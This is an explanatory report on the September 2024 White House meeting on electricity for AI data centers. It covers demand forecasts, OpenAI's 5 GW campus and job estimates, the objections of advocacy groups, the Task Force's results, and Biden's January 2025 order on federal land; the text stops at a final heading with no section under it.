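# The September 2024 White House meeting on power for AI data centers

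## Who met at the White House on September 12, 2024, and why?

On September 12, 2024, senior Biden administration officials met twelve leaders from the technology and power industries at the White House. They discussed electricity, permits and workers for AI data centers, the large buildings of computer servers used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The leaders included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Ruth Porat of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Later that day, the White House announced a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure to coordinate federal policy, along with several measures on permits and clean energy. According to CNN's advance report on the meeting, *Mr ChatGPT and other AI power players*, senior White House officials had never before met technology executives to discuss AI's demand for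 energy.

### Why electricity had become the constraint

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The Asterisk magazine article *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* compares the electricity use of a 100 MW data center to that of a small city. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly took 30 MW to train. Forecasts cited in the article put large training runs at 5 GW within five years, more than 160 times as much.

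National estimates were less startling, and in September 2024 the Energy Department was still preparing its own. Bloomberg's *White House Launches AI Data Center Task Force with Industry Experts* (2024) reports that the department expected total US electricity demand to rise 15% to 20% over the next decade, with data centers one of several causes. It also cites a May estimate from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit whose chief executive attended the meeting, that data centers could use as much as 9% of US generation by 2030, up from 4% of load in 2023.

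Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, wrote the department's assessment, which came out that December. It estimated that data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), a review of power and permitting from the administration's final month in office, rounded the forecast to roughly 7–12%. Its summary gives these figures as shares of "energy", but its table and the Berkeley Lab assessment give them as shares of electricity. The difference is large because energy also includes the fuel that cars and furnaces burn.

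Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) have since updated the laboratory's estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They count the servers and AI chips that manufacturers ship, multiply by the electricity each device uses in a year, and add the electricity used by cooling and other equipment. They estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. One gigawatt (GW) of constant demand uses 8.76 TWh in a year, so under the central forecast average demand would rise from about 22 GW in 2024 to about 74 GW in 2030.

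The forecast that officials adopted in January 2025 has held up fairly well so far. The 2024 figure was at the low end of the laboratory's earlier range, partly because fewer AI chips had shipped than first reported, and the new central estimate for 2028 is in the middle of that range. EPRI has revised its numbers more sharply. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, whereas 9% was the top of EPRI's 2024 range.

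The worry in 2024 was that power plants and transmission lines would not keep pace with this growth, causing a shortage. One reason was interconnection, the study and approval process for connecting a power plant or large electricity user to the grid. According to the White House assessment, the median time from connection request to operation was five years for power projects that came online in 2023. Projects built between 2000 and 2007 had typically taken less than two years. More than 2,500 GW of proposed generation and storage was waiting in interconnection queues.

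Those figures are for power plants and storage. The problem was pressing because data centers needed power sooner. Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centers, were asking utilities for connections of 300 to 1,000 MW or more, with lead times of one to three years, so a developer could finish a building well before new plants were ready to serve it. Location made this worse, since fifteen states held 80% of US data centers, and in Virginia alone data centers added 2.2 GW of consumption in 2023. Developers also struggled to find places where the grid had spare capacity, because utilities treat information about their operating limits as sensitive.

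Permitting, the process of obtaining government approval to build, added further delay. The assessment gives these rough times:

- about four years to construct new transmission lines where a site lacks them;
- about four years for a full environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies to certain federally funded power projects;
- one and a half to two years for an Army Corps of Engineers permit at sites near federal wetlands;
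- widely varying times, sometimes years, for state and local zoning and land-use approvals.

Companies can generally seek the approvals at the same time, so the total wait can be shorter than the sum of the individual waits. The federal government does not regulate AI data centers as such. It influences them mostly through the power lines and plants that serve them and through clean air and clean water law, while local governments decide on zoning. A White House meeting could therefore speed up only part of the process.

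A sudden rise in electricity demand also made it harder for President Biden to reach his goal of a carbon-free power sector by 2035. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm had said in June that the administration was asking technology companies to invest in new climate-friendly generation, according to Gardner and Heavey's Reuters report, *Tech, US officials discuss AI development, power needs at White House*. Utilities were included because computing on this scale depends on reliable electricity, according to the Associated Press account in Newsday (2024). But the market was not sure to deliver clean power. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts cited in Axios' *Biden team looks to ease AI-climate collision* (2024) expected data centers to drive construction of gas plants alongside solar and batteries, because all three are relatively quick to build.

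### The participants

In its readout, the official summary of the meeting, the White House named everyone it counted as a participant, including twelve people from industry.

| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Sam Altman, CEO, OpenAI; Dario Amodei, CEO, Anthropic |
| Cloud and internet companies | Matt Garman, CEO, Amazon Web Services; Javier Olivan, chief operating officer, Meta; Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer, Alphabet; Brad Smith, president and vice chairman, Microsoft |
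| Chipmaker | Jensen Huang, founder and CEO, Nvidia |
| Data-center operators | Michael Intrator, CEO, CoreWeave; Chad Williams, chairman and CEO, Quality Technology Services (QTS) |
| Power companies | Calvin Butler, president and CEO, Exelon; Andres Gluski, president and CEO, AES |
| Research institute | Arshad Mansoor, president and CEO, EPRI |

Eighteen officials attended for the government. Two were Cabinet secretaries, Granholm and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Six were senior White House staff: Chief of Staff Jeff Zients, his deputy Bruce Reed, National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, and the climate advisers John Podesta and Ali Zaidi. The other ten were Kristine Lucius, who advised Vice President Harris on domestic policy; Navtej Dhillon, Neelesh Nerurkar and Jack Groarke of the National Economic Council; Ben Buchanan, the special advisor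 for AI; Tarun Chhabra and Benjamin Della Rocca, who worked on technology and national security; Christopher Davis and Carla Frisch of the Energy Department; and Ted Dean of Commerce.

Neither Biden nor Harris is on the list, which fits CNN's advance report that neither would attend. The list also includes nobody from the Army Corps of Engineers or the Permitting Council, the federal body that coordinates approvals for large projects, although the White House assigned work to both that day. Also absent are state utility regulators and regional grid operators, who have much influence over new grid connections.

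Three of the eighteen officials later went to work for or advise Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported for the news site Semafor that the company had hired Chhabra and that Buchanan was an adviser. An official biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026), lists Chhabra as Anthropic's head of national security policy. The third is Della Rocca, according to *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), a newsletter by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such moves. The group also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have partnered with a worker-retraining nonprofit that Raimondo co-leads. None of these accounts connects the later positions to the September meeting.

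### The record of the discussion

The White House appears never to have published a transcript or minutes. In its readout, it described the agenda as clean energy, permitting and workforce requirements for large AI data centers, and wrote that industry leaders had committed to "partnering closely" with the government. It did not attribute remarks to any individual. The January 2025 assessment's passage on the meeting largely repeats this wording.

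At a briefing that afternoon, a reporter asked Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether the companies and the administration had reached any agreements (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2024). She referred reporters to the forthcoming readout, confirmed that the meeting had taken place that morning, and said it had focused on public-private collaboration and on the industry's workforce, permitting and infrastructure needs. White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson gave reporters almost the same sentence as Jean-Pierre about building data centers in the United States and developing the technology responsibly, so the two statements are better read as one prepared position than as separate accounts.

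"We're at the beginning of a new industrial revolution," Huang told CNBC on the way out, describing an industry that would produce intelligence and need energy to do it (*Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google execs meet with White House*). Huang said that everybody had to understand the coming needs, opportunities and challenges, and that the pace of growth would probably require the public and private sectors to work together. Huang also said Nvidia was moving its new Blackwell chip into full-volume production. The remarks are the most direct statement of the industry's case from that day, though Huang heads a company that sells more chips when its customers can find more power.

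OpenAI's spokesperson thanked the White House for recognizing infrastructure as a priority both for jobs and for spreading the benefits of AI. The company also shared with officials an analysis of what building a large data center would do for jobs and economic output in sample states such as Wisconsin and Texas, a person familiar with the matter told CNBC. In a statement issued through Google and quoted by Bloomberg, Porat called the meeting "an important opportunity" to modernize the grid and expand its capacity. Amazon gave the closest thing to an on-the-record account of the conversation from a company that took part. It said in the Associated Press report in Newsday that attendees had discussed modernizing the grid, faster permits for new projects and ways to bring carbon-free energy onto the grid.

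Unnamed people familiar with the meeting told CNBC that the topics included AI's energy use, data-center capacity, grid capacity and semiconductor manufacturing. Chip manufacturing is not in the readout. An earlier version of Bloomberg's story, which Insurance Journal carried, cited people familiar with the discussion who listed permitting, workforce, power demands and the economic effects of data centers. The two lists are compatible, but neither shows who asked for what or whether anyone disagreed.

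Amodei's and Smith's reasons for attending are less clear. Anthropic and Microsoft both declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the press accounts quote neither executive. In a 2024 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, Amodei described the scale of construction in dollars rather than watts. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported his guess that leading companies were then operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion, might pass $10 billion in 2026, and would aim for $100 billion clusters by 2027. Anthropic gave power figures only later, writing in a 2025 policy paper that the United States would need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028, and that training the most advanced models would by then require 5 GW data centers. Those figures are not evidence of what was discussed at the September meeting. Microsoft's purchases give some indication of its interest in power. Eight days after the meeting,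 news broke that the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would reopen to supply the company.

### The objections of October 4

Criticism began within a day. In FedScoop's *White House pushes AI infrastructure following meeting with tech CEOs*, Ryan Gerety, director of the Athena Coalition, an alliance of progressive organizations, said that coal plants were staying open to serve the richest corporations and that the public would face higher energy bills. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council complained that data-center growth in Virginia lacked transparency.

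On October 4, 35 organizations, including Athena, made a fuller case in a letter to Biden, Zients and Brainard. The National Consumer Law Center (2024), one of the signers, published the text. The signers first complained that the roundtable was "notably devoid of input" from public interest groups, including climate, labor and consumer advocates. The White House's list of participants supports this complaint. The readout mentions jobs for pipefitters and electrical workers, but no union appears among the participants, and only officials were there to represent households that pay electricity bills.

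The signers also objected to the companies themselves. The administration was suing Alphabet, Amazon and Meta under antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into AI partnerships that covered Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Alphabet, and the Justice Department had reportedly sent subpoenas to Nvidia. These matters involved seven of the twelve invited organizations, though only the lawsuits alleged illegal conduct. The signers worried that the race to build data centers and secure exclusive power deals would entrench the concentration that the lawsuits were meant to break up.

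Their third argument was about cost and pollution. They said states were giving technology companies exemptions from sales and utility taxes, property tax abatements and income tax credits, while utility customers faced higher prices. They also accused technology companies of underreporting their climate impact and retreating from promises to cut emissions. But the White House wrote in its readout that hyperscalers had "reaffirmed their commitments" to net zero emissions and to buying clean energy. Neither document includes a company-by-company account that would show which claim is correct.

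The administration said the United States could have the data centers without these harms. It wanted American workers to build them in the country, clean energy to power them, and energy costs to stay low for consumers. Axios noted that the energy measures relied on cooperation with companies rather than regulation. In the January 2025 assessment, the White House addressed two of the signers' concerns, writing that data centers must not crowd out other electricity users or raise their bills, and that agencies should avoid rules that favor dominant firms.

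The administration, though, had an aim on consumer costs but not yet a policy. None of the measures it announced on September 12 dealt directly with electricity rates. Four months later, it still listed the effect of data centers on household bills and possible changes to utility tariffs as questions for the government to assess.

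## What did OpenAI propose, and do its figures hold up?

OpenAI proposed building data centers in the US that would each draw 5 GW, and gave officials estimates of the jobs and economic output that one site would bring to a state. Its estimate of on-site staff is plausible. The much larger totals for jobs and output come from a method that leaves out offsetting losses, so they are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

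### From chip plants abroad to data centers at home

OpenAI's proposal was a reduced version of an older plan. Late in 2023, Altman began asking investors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Asian chipmakers and Washington officials to join a multitrillion-dollar effort to build chip plants and data centers around the world. *OpenAI's plan to make artificial intelligence flow like electricity* (Metz and Mickle, 2024), a New York Times article carried in full by the Oman Observer (2024), describes this effort based on accounts from nine people close to the discussions. The UAE would pay for several chip plants, which would lower costs for manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC and let Nvidia produce more chips. OpenAI also discussed putting data centers in the UAE, which had spare electricity.

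The size of the plan is disputed. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted up to $7 trillion, which Fortune (2024) compared to twice Britain's annual output. Two people told the Times that Altman had given TSMC's executives the same figure, for 36 chip plants and additional data centers. The Times put the cost of a plant at up to $43 billion. At that price 36 plants would cost about $1.5 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion would have had to go elsewhere. OpenAI denied ever considering multitrillion-dollar projects. Its spokesperson said the company was exploring projects in the hundreds of billions of dollars, though AI infrastructure worldwide might cost trillions over several decades.

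Some White House officials and congressional leaders feared that the UAE's role would give China indirect access to important technology, and US companies needed export-control approval to build there. OpenAI widened its search to Japan and Germany. In Tokyo that spring, executives described data centers running on nuclear plants that had closed after the Fukushima disaster, and a Japanese official laughed at the request for 5 GW. In Germany, they explored a North Sea site with 7 GW of offshore wind. Under political pressure, the company then turned to the United States, where it hoped to win officials over by helping to build there first. The talks with the UAE and the Commerce Department continued.

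The Information had reported in March 2024, six months before the meeting, that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a 5 GW site called Stargate, according to Data Center Dynamics. OpenAI reused the name for the program it announced in January 2025.

### What Altman told officials

Altman presented the plan at the September 12 meeting, two people familiar with the discussion told the Times. According to the newspaper, he told Raimondo, Sullivan and other officials that data centers would help reindustrialize America and create as many as 500,000 jobs. He also warned that the country could fall behind China, and that China would work with the UAE if the United States did not. No official record confirms or contradicts this account.

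The figure of 500,000 jobs is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other statements. On the same day, the company publicly cited a possible 40,000 jobs, Insurance Journal reported. OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) models the same campus in each of twelve states, and its average for one site is close to that number. The operating jobs for all twelve total 496,167. Altman may have had that sum in mind, though nobody has confirmed it. If so, the 500,000 jobs would require twelve campuses, 60 GW of power and $1.2 trillion.

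Reports also differ on when officials received the study. CNBC reported the same day that OpenAI had shared its analysis, but didn't say when. Bloomberg, in *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout*, wrote that the company shared the document "following" the meeting. The Times reported that Altman presented it at the meeting. All three could be true if Altman described the findings at the meeting and the company sent the document that afternoon. The study became public later, when OpenAI attached it to comments for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. OpenAI (2024) posted those comments on November 4.

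### The model campus

OpenAI described a single campus of 30 million square feet with 2 million GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. It would cost $100 billion, employ 14,000 construction workers and bring in $40 billion of revenue a year. Simple division gives a sense of the assumptions:

- **Power per chip:** 5 GW across 2 million GPUs is 2.5 kilowatts each, which also has to cover cooling, networking and everything else on the site.
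- **Cost per chip:** $100 billion across 2 million GPUs is $50,000 each, buildings included.
- **Electricity:** 5 GW running at full load all year uses 43.8 TWh, around 1% of US electricity and almost a quarter of what all US data centers used in 2024.
- **Staff:** OpenAI assumed 80 employees per 100 MW, which gives 4,000.

Virginia's whole data-center industry uses about as much power as this one campus would. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a report by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, estimated that more than 8,000 people, including contractors, worked full-time at the state's data centers in fiscal 2023. With roughly 5,050 MW in use, that is about 160 people per 100 MW, twice OpenAI's ratio. OpenAI therefore did not inflate its staff estimate, and one very large campus could well need fewer people than 150 separate sites.

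The construction cost also looks reasonable for a 2024 estimate. JLARC's example of a typical modern data center costs $1,000 to $1,300 per square foot to build and equip. OpenAI's campus works out to about $3,300 per square foot, and it would have twice as much power per square foot as Virginia's data centers.

OpenAI's estimate that the campus would earn $40 billion a year has less support. That is around 13 times the company's total sales at the time, which the Times reported as a little over $3 billion a year, against about $7 billion in spending. OpenAI attributed both the $40 billion and the campus's $28 billion of annual costs to its own internal analysis. It did not break down either figure, so outsiders cannot check the calculations.

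### How 4,000 jobs become 48,000

OpenAI estimated the wider effects with an input-output model from the software company IMPLAN. The model uses fixed ratios between industries to estimate jobs and output from spending. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains the three parts of the calculation. Direct jobs are at the project itself, indirect jobs are at its suppliers, and induced jobs come from workers spending their wages at places such as shops and restaurants.

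Each round of spending is smaller than the last, because some money is saved or leaves the region. If 40 cents of every dollar is spent again locally, one dollar leads to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1/(1 − 0.4), or about $1.67 of total spending. An input-output model does this calculation for every industry at once, using a table of what each one buys from the others, and converts the result into jobs.

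For Texas, OpenAI's results were:

| | Direct | Indirect | Induced | Total jobs | State GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 14,000 | 8,378 | 21,962 | 44,340 | $7.1 billion |
| Operation, per year | 4,000 | 27,933 | 16,346 | 48,279 | $20.4 billion |

The two totals should not be added because most of the construction jobs end when the building work does. OpenAI gave no construction period, so it is unclear how many years of work the 44,340 jobs represent.

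The operating total is more questionable. It implies that each job at the campus supports eleven others in Texas. JLARC's consultants used IMPLAN's model to estimate that Virginia's entire data center industry supports 15,000 operating jobs and $2.7 billion of state GDP a year. OpenAI's figures for its Texas campus, which has about the same power demand, are three times as high for jobs and more than seven times as high for GDP.

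Some of that gap is justified. JLARC used average spending from fiscal 2021 to 2023, when Virginia's industry was smaller, while OpenAI used 2028 dollars and assumed a campus full of expensive AI chips. But Virginia's data-center space has only about doubled since 2020, so growth does not explain a sevenfold difference. Most of the gap probably comes from OpenAI's assumed revenue and operating costs.

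OpenAI's figures also differ from Virginia's in how they divide jobs between construction and operation. In Virginia, construction accounted for 80% of the jobs, and JLARC concluded that the industry would have to keep growing to maintain its economic effect. OpenAI called each data center "a hub of durable economic growth", and in its figures operation supports more jobs than construction in seven of twelve states.

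### What the model leaves out

OpenAI described its estimates as "intentionally low" because they exclude new power plants and chip factories. It also left out computers, networking equipment and software when it estimated the effects of construction. That was sensible for a state-level study. In Virginia, IT and mechanical equipment made up 68% of data-center investment, and most of that money went to companies in other states.

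Other features of the method raise its estimates. Bess and Ambargis (2011), then at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, explain in *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis* that these models assume prices stay fixed however much a project buys and employers can always find more workers at the going wage. A job of four hours a week counts the same as one of forty. Many analysts therefore treat the results as upper bounds. The Government of British Columbia says its own model similarly assumes that extra demand for labor always creates employment and never just moves workers from one employer to another.

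These assumptions are a poor fit for a $100 billion project. IMPLAN's *Input-Output Model Assumptions* tells users to judge whether unlimited supplies of labor and materials are realistic, especially for large-scale impacts. OpenAI's *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth* suggests that they are not. It warns of a shortage of electricians and construction workers, and cites a McKinsey estimate that the country could be short of up to 400,000 trade workers. If electricians are scarce, many of those who build the campus will come from other projects, which will then be delayed or cost more. The model cannot subtract those losses. Even so, OpenAI labeled the operating jobs "net new".

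The GDP figures include profits and depreciation of equipment as well as wages. Of the $20.4 billion for Texas, only $4.2 billion is labor income. Much of the rest could go to owners and investors who live elsewhere.

Researchers have since measured the local effects of data centers, and they disagree about the size of the benefit. *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) compares places where companies built data centers with places where they announced projects and then canceled them. Its estimates imply roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) is more positive, finding lasting gains in total employment, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices. Neither result can simply be scaled up to 5 GW, but both studies estimate what a region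 gained beyond what would have happened anyway, which OpenAI's method does not.

### Errors in the letter to the NTIA

OpenAI mistakenly reported operating jobs as construction jobs when it summarized the study for the NTIA. It wrote that "constructing" a 5 GW data center in Texas could create and support more than 48,000 jobs, but that is the study's figure for operating the data center. The construction figure is 44,340. OpenAI made the same mistake for West Virginia and Wisconsin, where it understated the construction jobs, so the error does not look like an attempt to exaggerate.

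The letter also puts the contribution to a state's GDP at between $17 billion and $20 billion, but the study's figure for West Virginia is $16.2 billion. The letter attributes the contribution to "constructing and operating" the site, although the range covers only a year of operation. Construction would add between $5.6 billion and $7.1 billion, depending on the state. These errors are small in dollar terms, but a reader of the letter could easily mistake annual results for one-time ones.

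### Could anyone supply the power?

Power executives doubted that the plan was possible. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation, told Bloomberg he had heard that Altman was talking about five to seven sites of 5 GW each. "I don't believe it's feasible as an engineer," Dominguez said, adding that it was certainly not possible in time to address national security. Seven sites would need 35 GW, more than a third of the combined output of all US nuclear plants. Dominguez was not hostile to data centers, since Constellation was reopening Three Mile Island for Microsoft.

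John Ketchum, chief executive of the energy company NextEra, was less dismissive. He had said in June that technology companies were already asking for sites that could support 5 GW, about the power demand of Miami. Finding a 5 GW site would take some work, he said, though some places could fit 1 GW. Supplying 5 GW would take new wind and solar farms, batteries and a grid connection.

*OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024) quotes Alex de Vries, who studies the energy use of digital technology, on a further problem. Utilities keep spare capacity for peaks in demand, but data centers run around the clock. "How many grids have an entire Miami in spare capacity, all the time?" de Vries asked.

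OpenAI's side responded through unnamed sources. One told Bloomberg that the company would start with one data center and might expand from there. Another told Data Center Dynamics that the study concerned one potential facility, modeled in different states, and that 5 GW was "illustrative of the level of scale we and many believe is needed". These replies address the objection to building seven sites better than the objection to building even one. They also leave Altman's reported figure of 500,000 jobs unsupported, since no single site in the study comes close to that number.

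Dominguez's point about timing was the strongest, because OpenAI had presented the project as urgent. In its NTIA letter, OpenAI itself estimated that developers could build gas and solar plants in under two years but that transmission lines could take ten years or more. A 5 GW campus could therefore be built quickly only if it was near existing lines or had its own power plants. OpenAI still went on to make larger plans. By September 2025, it had announced one with Nvidia for up to 10 GW, on top of 17 GW of other projects, Fortune (2025) reported.

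### "There is no third option"

OpenAI based its case for urgency on competition with China. Its study said that $175 billion in global infrastructure funds was waiting to be invested. The company argued that this money would certainly go somewhere, and that there was "no third option" besides US-backed projects that spread the benefits of AI and Chinese-backed projects that strengthen autocratic power.

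The phrase came from a Washington Post op-ed that Altman had published in July. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, reported that the op-ed was about whether democracies or authoritarian governments would lead in AI. That choice may be too simple even for rival political systems, and the argument fails for investment funds because they have other options. OpenAI's footnote shows that the $175 billion was in general infrastructure funds for energy, telecommunications and utilities. Their managers could buy a Spanish wind farm or a Canadian phone network, or wait to invest. They could also pay for AI data centers in Japan or Germany, which OpenAI had been exploring a few months earlier.

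OpenAI also did not show that China needed money from foreign funds. It described China's AI infrastructure as centrally directed and listed state initiatives such as the approval of 11 nuclear reactors costing at least $31 billion. A government that can order such projects may not depend on foreign fund managers.

A more modest argument still holds, which is that China builds power plants faster and electricity limits how much AI a country can run. OpenAI emphasized this more a year later in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), which reports that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, a third of the US total. Capacity overstates the difference somewhat, since solar and wind farms produce their maximum only part of the time. But the comparison is relevant in a way that the $175 billion is not. It supports building more generating capacity in the United States, but it doesn't show that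 any particular campus should go ahead or that the public should help pay for it.

### What OpenAI wanted from the government

In its letter to the NTIA, OpenAI asked for grants and other incentives, faster permitting, and federal research on cooling and energy efficiency. It also suggested long-term agreements with governments to secure energy, water and workers. The company said it supported the goals of the National Environmental Policy Act but worried about the combined effect of many federal rules. It estimated that advanced AI might need 100 GW of new power by 2030, more than twice the 47 GW that Goldman Sachs had forecast for all US data-center growth.

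OpenAI (2024) made more specific requests on November 13, eight days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, in a blueprint with five proposals:

- **AI Economic Zones**, where state and federal governments would speed up permits for data centers, solar and wind farms, and the reopening of idle reactors. States that gave subsidies could require companies to share computing power with public universities.
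- **A National Transmission Highway Act**, modeled on the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, with new authority and funding for power lines, fiber-optic cables and gas pipelines.
- **Government backstops** for expensive energy projects, such as a commitment to buy the power, so that private investors would face less risk.
- **A North American compact** to ease the movement of capital, supplies and skilled workers, which could later extend to allies elsewhere, including the UAE.
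- **Help from the Navy**, which operates about 100 small reactors, in building civilian ones.

The proposal thus brought back the UAE, whose role in the original plan had worried officials, this time with safeguards for the technology. The request for backstops is in tension with the study. OpenAI had told officials that private money would certainly flow and that the only question was where. But if investors needed a public guarantee before they would pay for the power plants, their money was not certain. By September 2025 the company was also asking for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and for use of the Defense Production Act to give data centers priority for scarce equipment such as transformers and gas turbines.

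## What did the Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure do, and what outlasted it?

The Task Force coordinated federal help for data centers during the last four months of the Biden administration. It advised companies on their projects and held a session on connecting power plants to the grid, but the administration's own account names no project that the Task Force sped up. The later idea of leasing federal land for AI data centers outlasted the Task Force. Biden ordered agencies to do this in January 2025, and President Trump pursued it without Biden's terms on clean power and labor.

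### A coordinator with no permits to issue

The Task Force's leaders came from the White House's National Economic Council, National Security Council and deputy chief of staff's office. According to the White House readout, they would coordinate data-center policy across the government. They would look for opportunities with AI companies, make sure agencies had the resources to handle data-center projects, and have agencies name single points of contact. They would also work out which powers agencies already had and where Congress needed to change the law.

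Gibson Dunn told clients in *Biden Administration AI Data Center Push* (2024) that the seniority of these offices showed how much the project mattered to the administration. The offices had influence but do not issue permits or connect anyone to the grid, so the Task Force could get results only through the agencies, local governments and utilities that do.

### The other measures of September 12

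The White House also gave agencies four more specific jobs. The Permitting Council would work with data center developers to set timetables for federal approvals. It runs FAST-41, a program Congress created in 2015 that posts approval schedules for large projects on a public website. The council would also pay agencies that sped up their reviews of clean energy projects serving data centers, but not reviews of the data centers themselves. State and local permitting offices would get technical advice.

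The Energy Department would set up a team to help data-center owners find loans, grants, tax credits and technical assistance for clean power. Much of this was already under way. According to Gibson Dunn, the department had drawn up a list of such resources in August. In July, its advisory board had recommended bringing utilities and data-center developers together, and the department now planned a series of meetings to do so.

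The department would also keep sharing information about closed coal plants. A plant's grid connection can remain after the plant closes, and a data center that reuses it may avoid part of the wait for a new one. In its January 2025 assessment, the White House counted more than a hundred retired coal sites that might have suitable connections. Developers who take over old industrial land can also become liable for its pollution, so the assessment suggested using existing federal programs to protect and fund them.

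The Army Corps of Engineers issues nationwide permits, which set standard conditions for a class of construction work. A project that meets those conditions gets approval to build in wetlands or waters faster than it would through an individual permit. In September 2024 the Corps agreed to identify existing nationwide permits that data centers could use and to tell developers about them, but it did not promise a new one.

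Most of this package was advice about existing programs. Such advice can help a company that must deal with several agencies at once, but it does not shorten any agency's review.

The companies promised less. Industry leaders committed to cooperate more with policymakers through "ongoing dialogue and collaboration", but set no deadline or target. The hyperscalers reaffirmed their existing commitments to reach net zero carbon emissions and buy clean energy, which did not cover participants such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

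### What the Task Force delivered

The Task Force's best-documented activity is a session on October 29, 2024. The White House reported that the session brought together power companies, grid operators, software companies and nongovernmental organizations to discuss how AI and other software could connect clean energy to the grid faster. Grid operators had not been at the September meeting. At the time of the session, the projects waiting for a connection added up to about twice the country's existing generating capacity.

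At the session, the Energy Department announced a planned program to use AI to help clean energy developers submit applications that operators could evaluate faster. This appears to be the initiative that the January assessment valued at $30 million. Willie Phillips, chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, explained how a 2023 rule on connecting new plants would help. The session therefore dealt more with electricity supply than with data centers' own grid connections. The White House reported no agreement among the participants.

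The January assessment gives a longer list of results:

- The Task Force offered "tailored guidance" on critical projects to several AI infrastructure companies, and worked with agencies on resources and contact points.
- The Permitting Council worked with developers on timetables and gave money to agencies that sped up reviews of clean energy projects.
- The Energy Department's team met "numerous" data-center owners and operators, and the department shared information on coal sites and nuclear energy.
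- The Army Corps identified nationwide permits that could help and sent recommendations to several hyperscalers.

This is the administration's account of its own work. It does not name any company that received guidance, any permit that the Corps identified or any project that finished sooner, so outsiders cannot check how much the task force helped. Some of the list repeats the September announcement in the past tense. Four months was a short time to show results, given how long federal permits take.

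Other parts of the assessment suggest that the work was incomplete. Its recommendations include making the Permitting Council a single point of contact for data-center developers and extending an existing nationwide permit to more of their construction work. On the same day, Biden ordered permitting agencies to dedicate staff to AI infrastructure, an order that would have been less necessary if the Task Force had already arranged this.

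The assessment also recommended an arrangement with "institutional longevity" that would not depend on particular people. The Task Force had no such protection, and although the White House gave no end date for it, its leaders left office with Biden on January 20, 2025. Trump gave it no role in the data-center order he signed that July.

### Biden's plan for federal land

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. The text in AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, sets a fast schedule:

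- **February 28, 2025:** the Defense and Energy departments each identify at least three sites, if possible.
- **March 31:** the departments invite companies to submit proposals, which are due within 30 days.
- **June 30:** the departments announce the winners.
- **End of 2025:** agencies finish approving construction.
- **January 1, 2026:** companies start building.
- **End of 2027:** the data centers and their power supply run at full capacity.

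The later dates were targets, subject to legal requirements. For example, the Army Corps was to decide on water permits for these sites by the end of 2025 "or as soon as feasible" (Federal Register, 2025).

In return for the land and faster permits, companies would have to obtain enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. This is stricter than the common practice of buying enough clean energy to match a year's total use. A data center running at two in the morning would need clean power at that hour, which solar panels cannot provide without storage. Gas plants would qualify only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

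Developers would pay market value for the land and cover the costs of the power supply, transmission lines, environmental reviews and decommissioning. When choosing among proposals, the departments would consider plans to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices and use project labor agreements, which are union contracts signed before hiring begins. Data-center owners would also have to work with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate the national-security risks of their models.

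OpenAI had asked two months earlier for faster permits and government backstops. Biden offered faster permits, mainly on federal sites, but left the costs with developers. However, he told agencies to check whether their existing loan programs could support the projects.

The order is only loosely linked to the September meeting. The January assessment presents the meeting, the Task Force and the order as parts of one effort, and describes the order as consistent with many of the assessment's recommendations. But the assessment came from a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October, not from the Task Force. The order's sections on purpose and policy mention neither the meeting nor the Task Force, and leasing federal land was not among the September 12 measures. The order and the meeting clearly share themes, but there is no evidence that anyone at the meeting asked for the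 order's plan.

### What Trump kept and dropped

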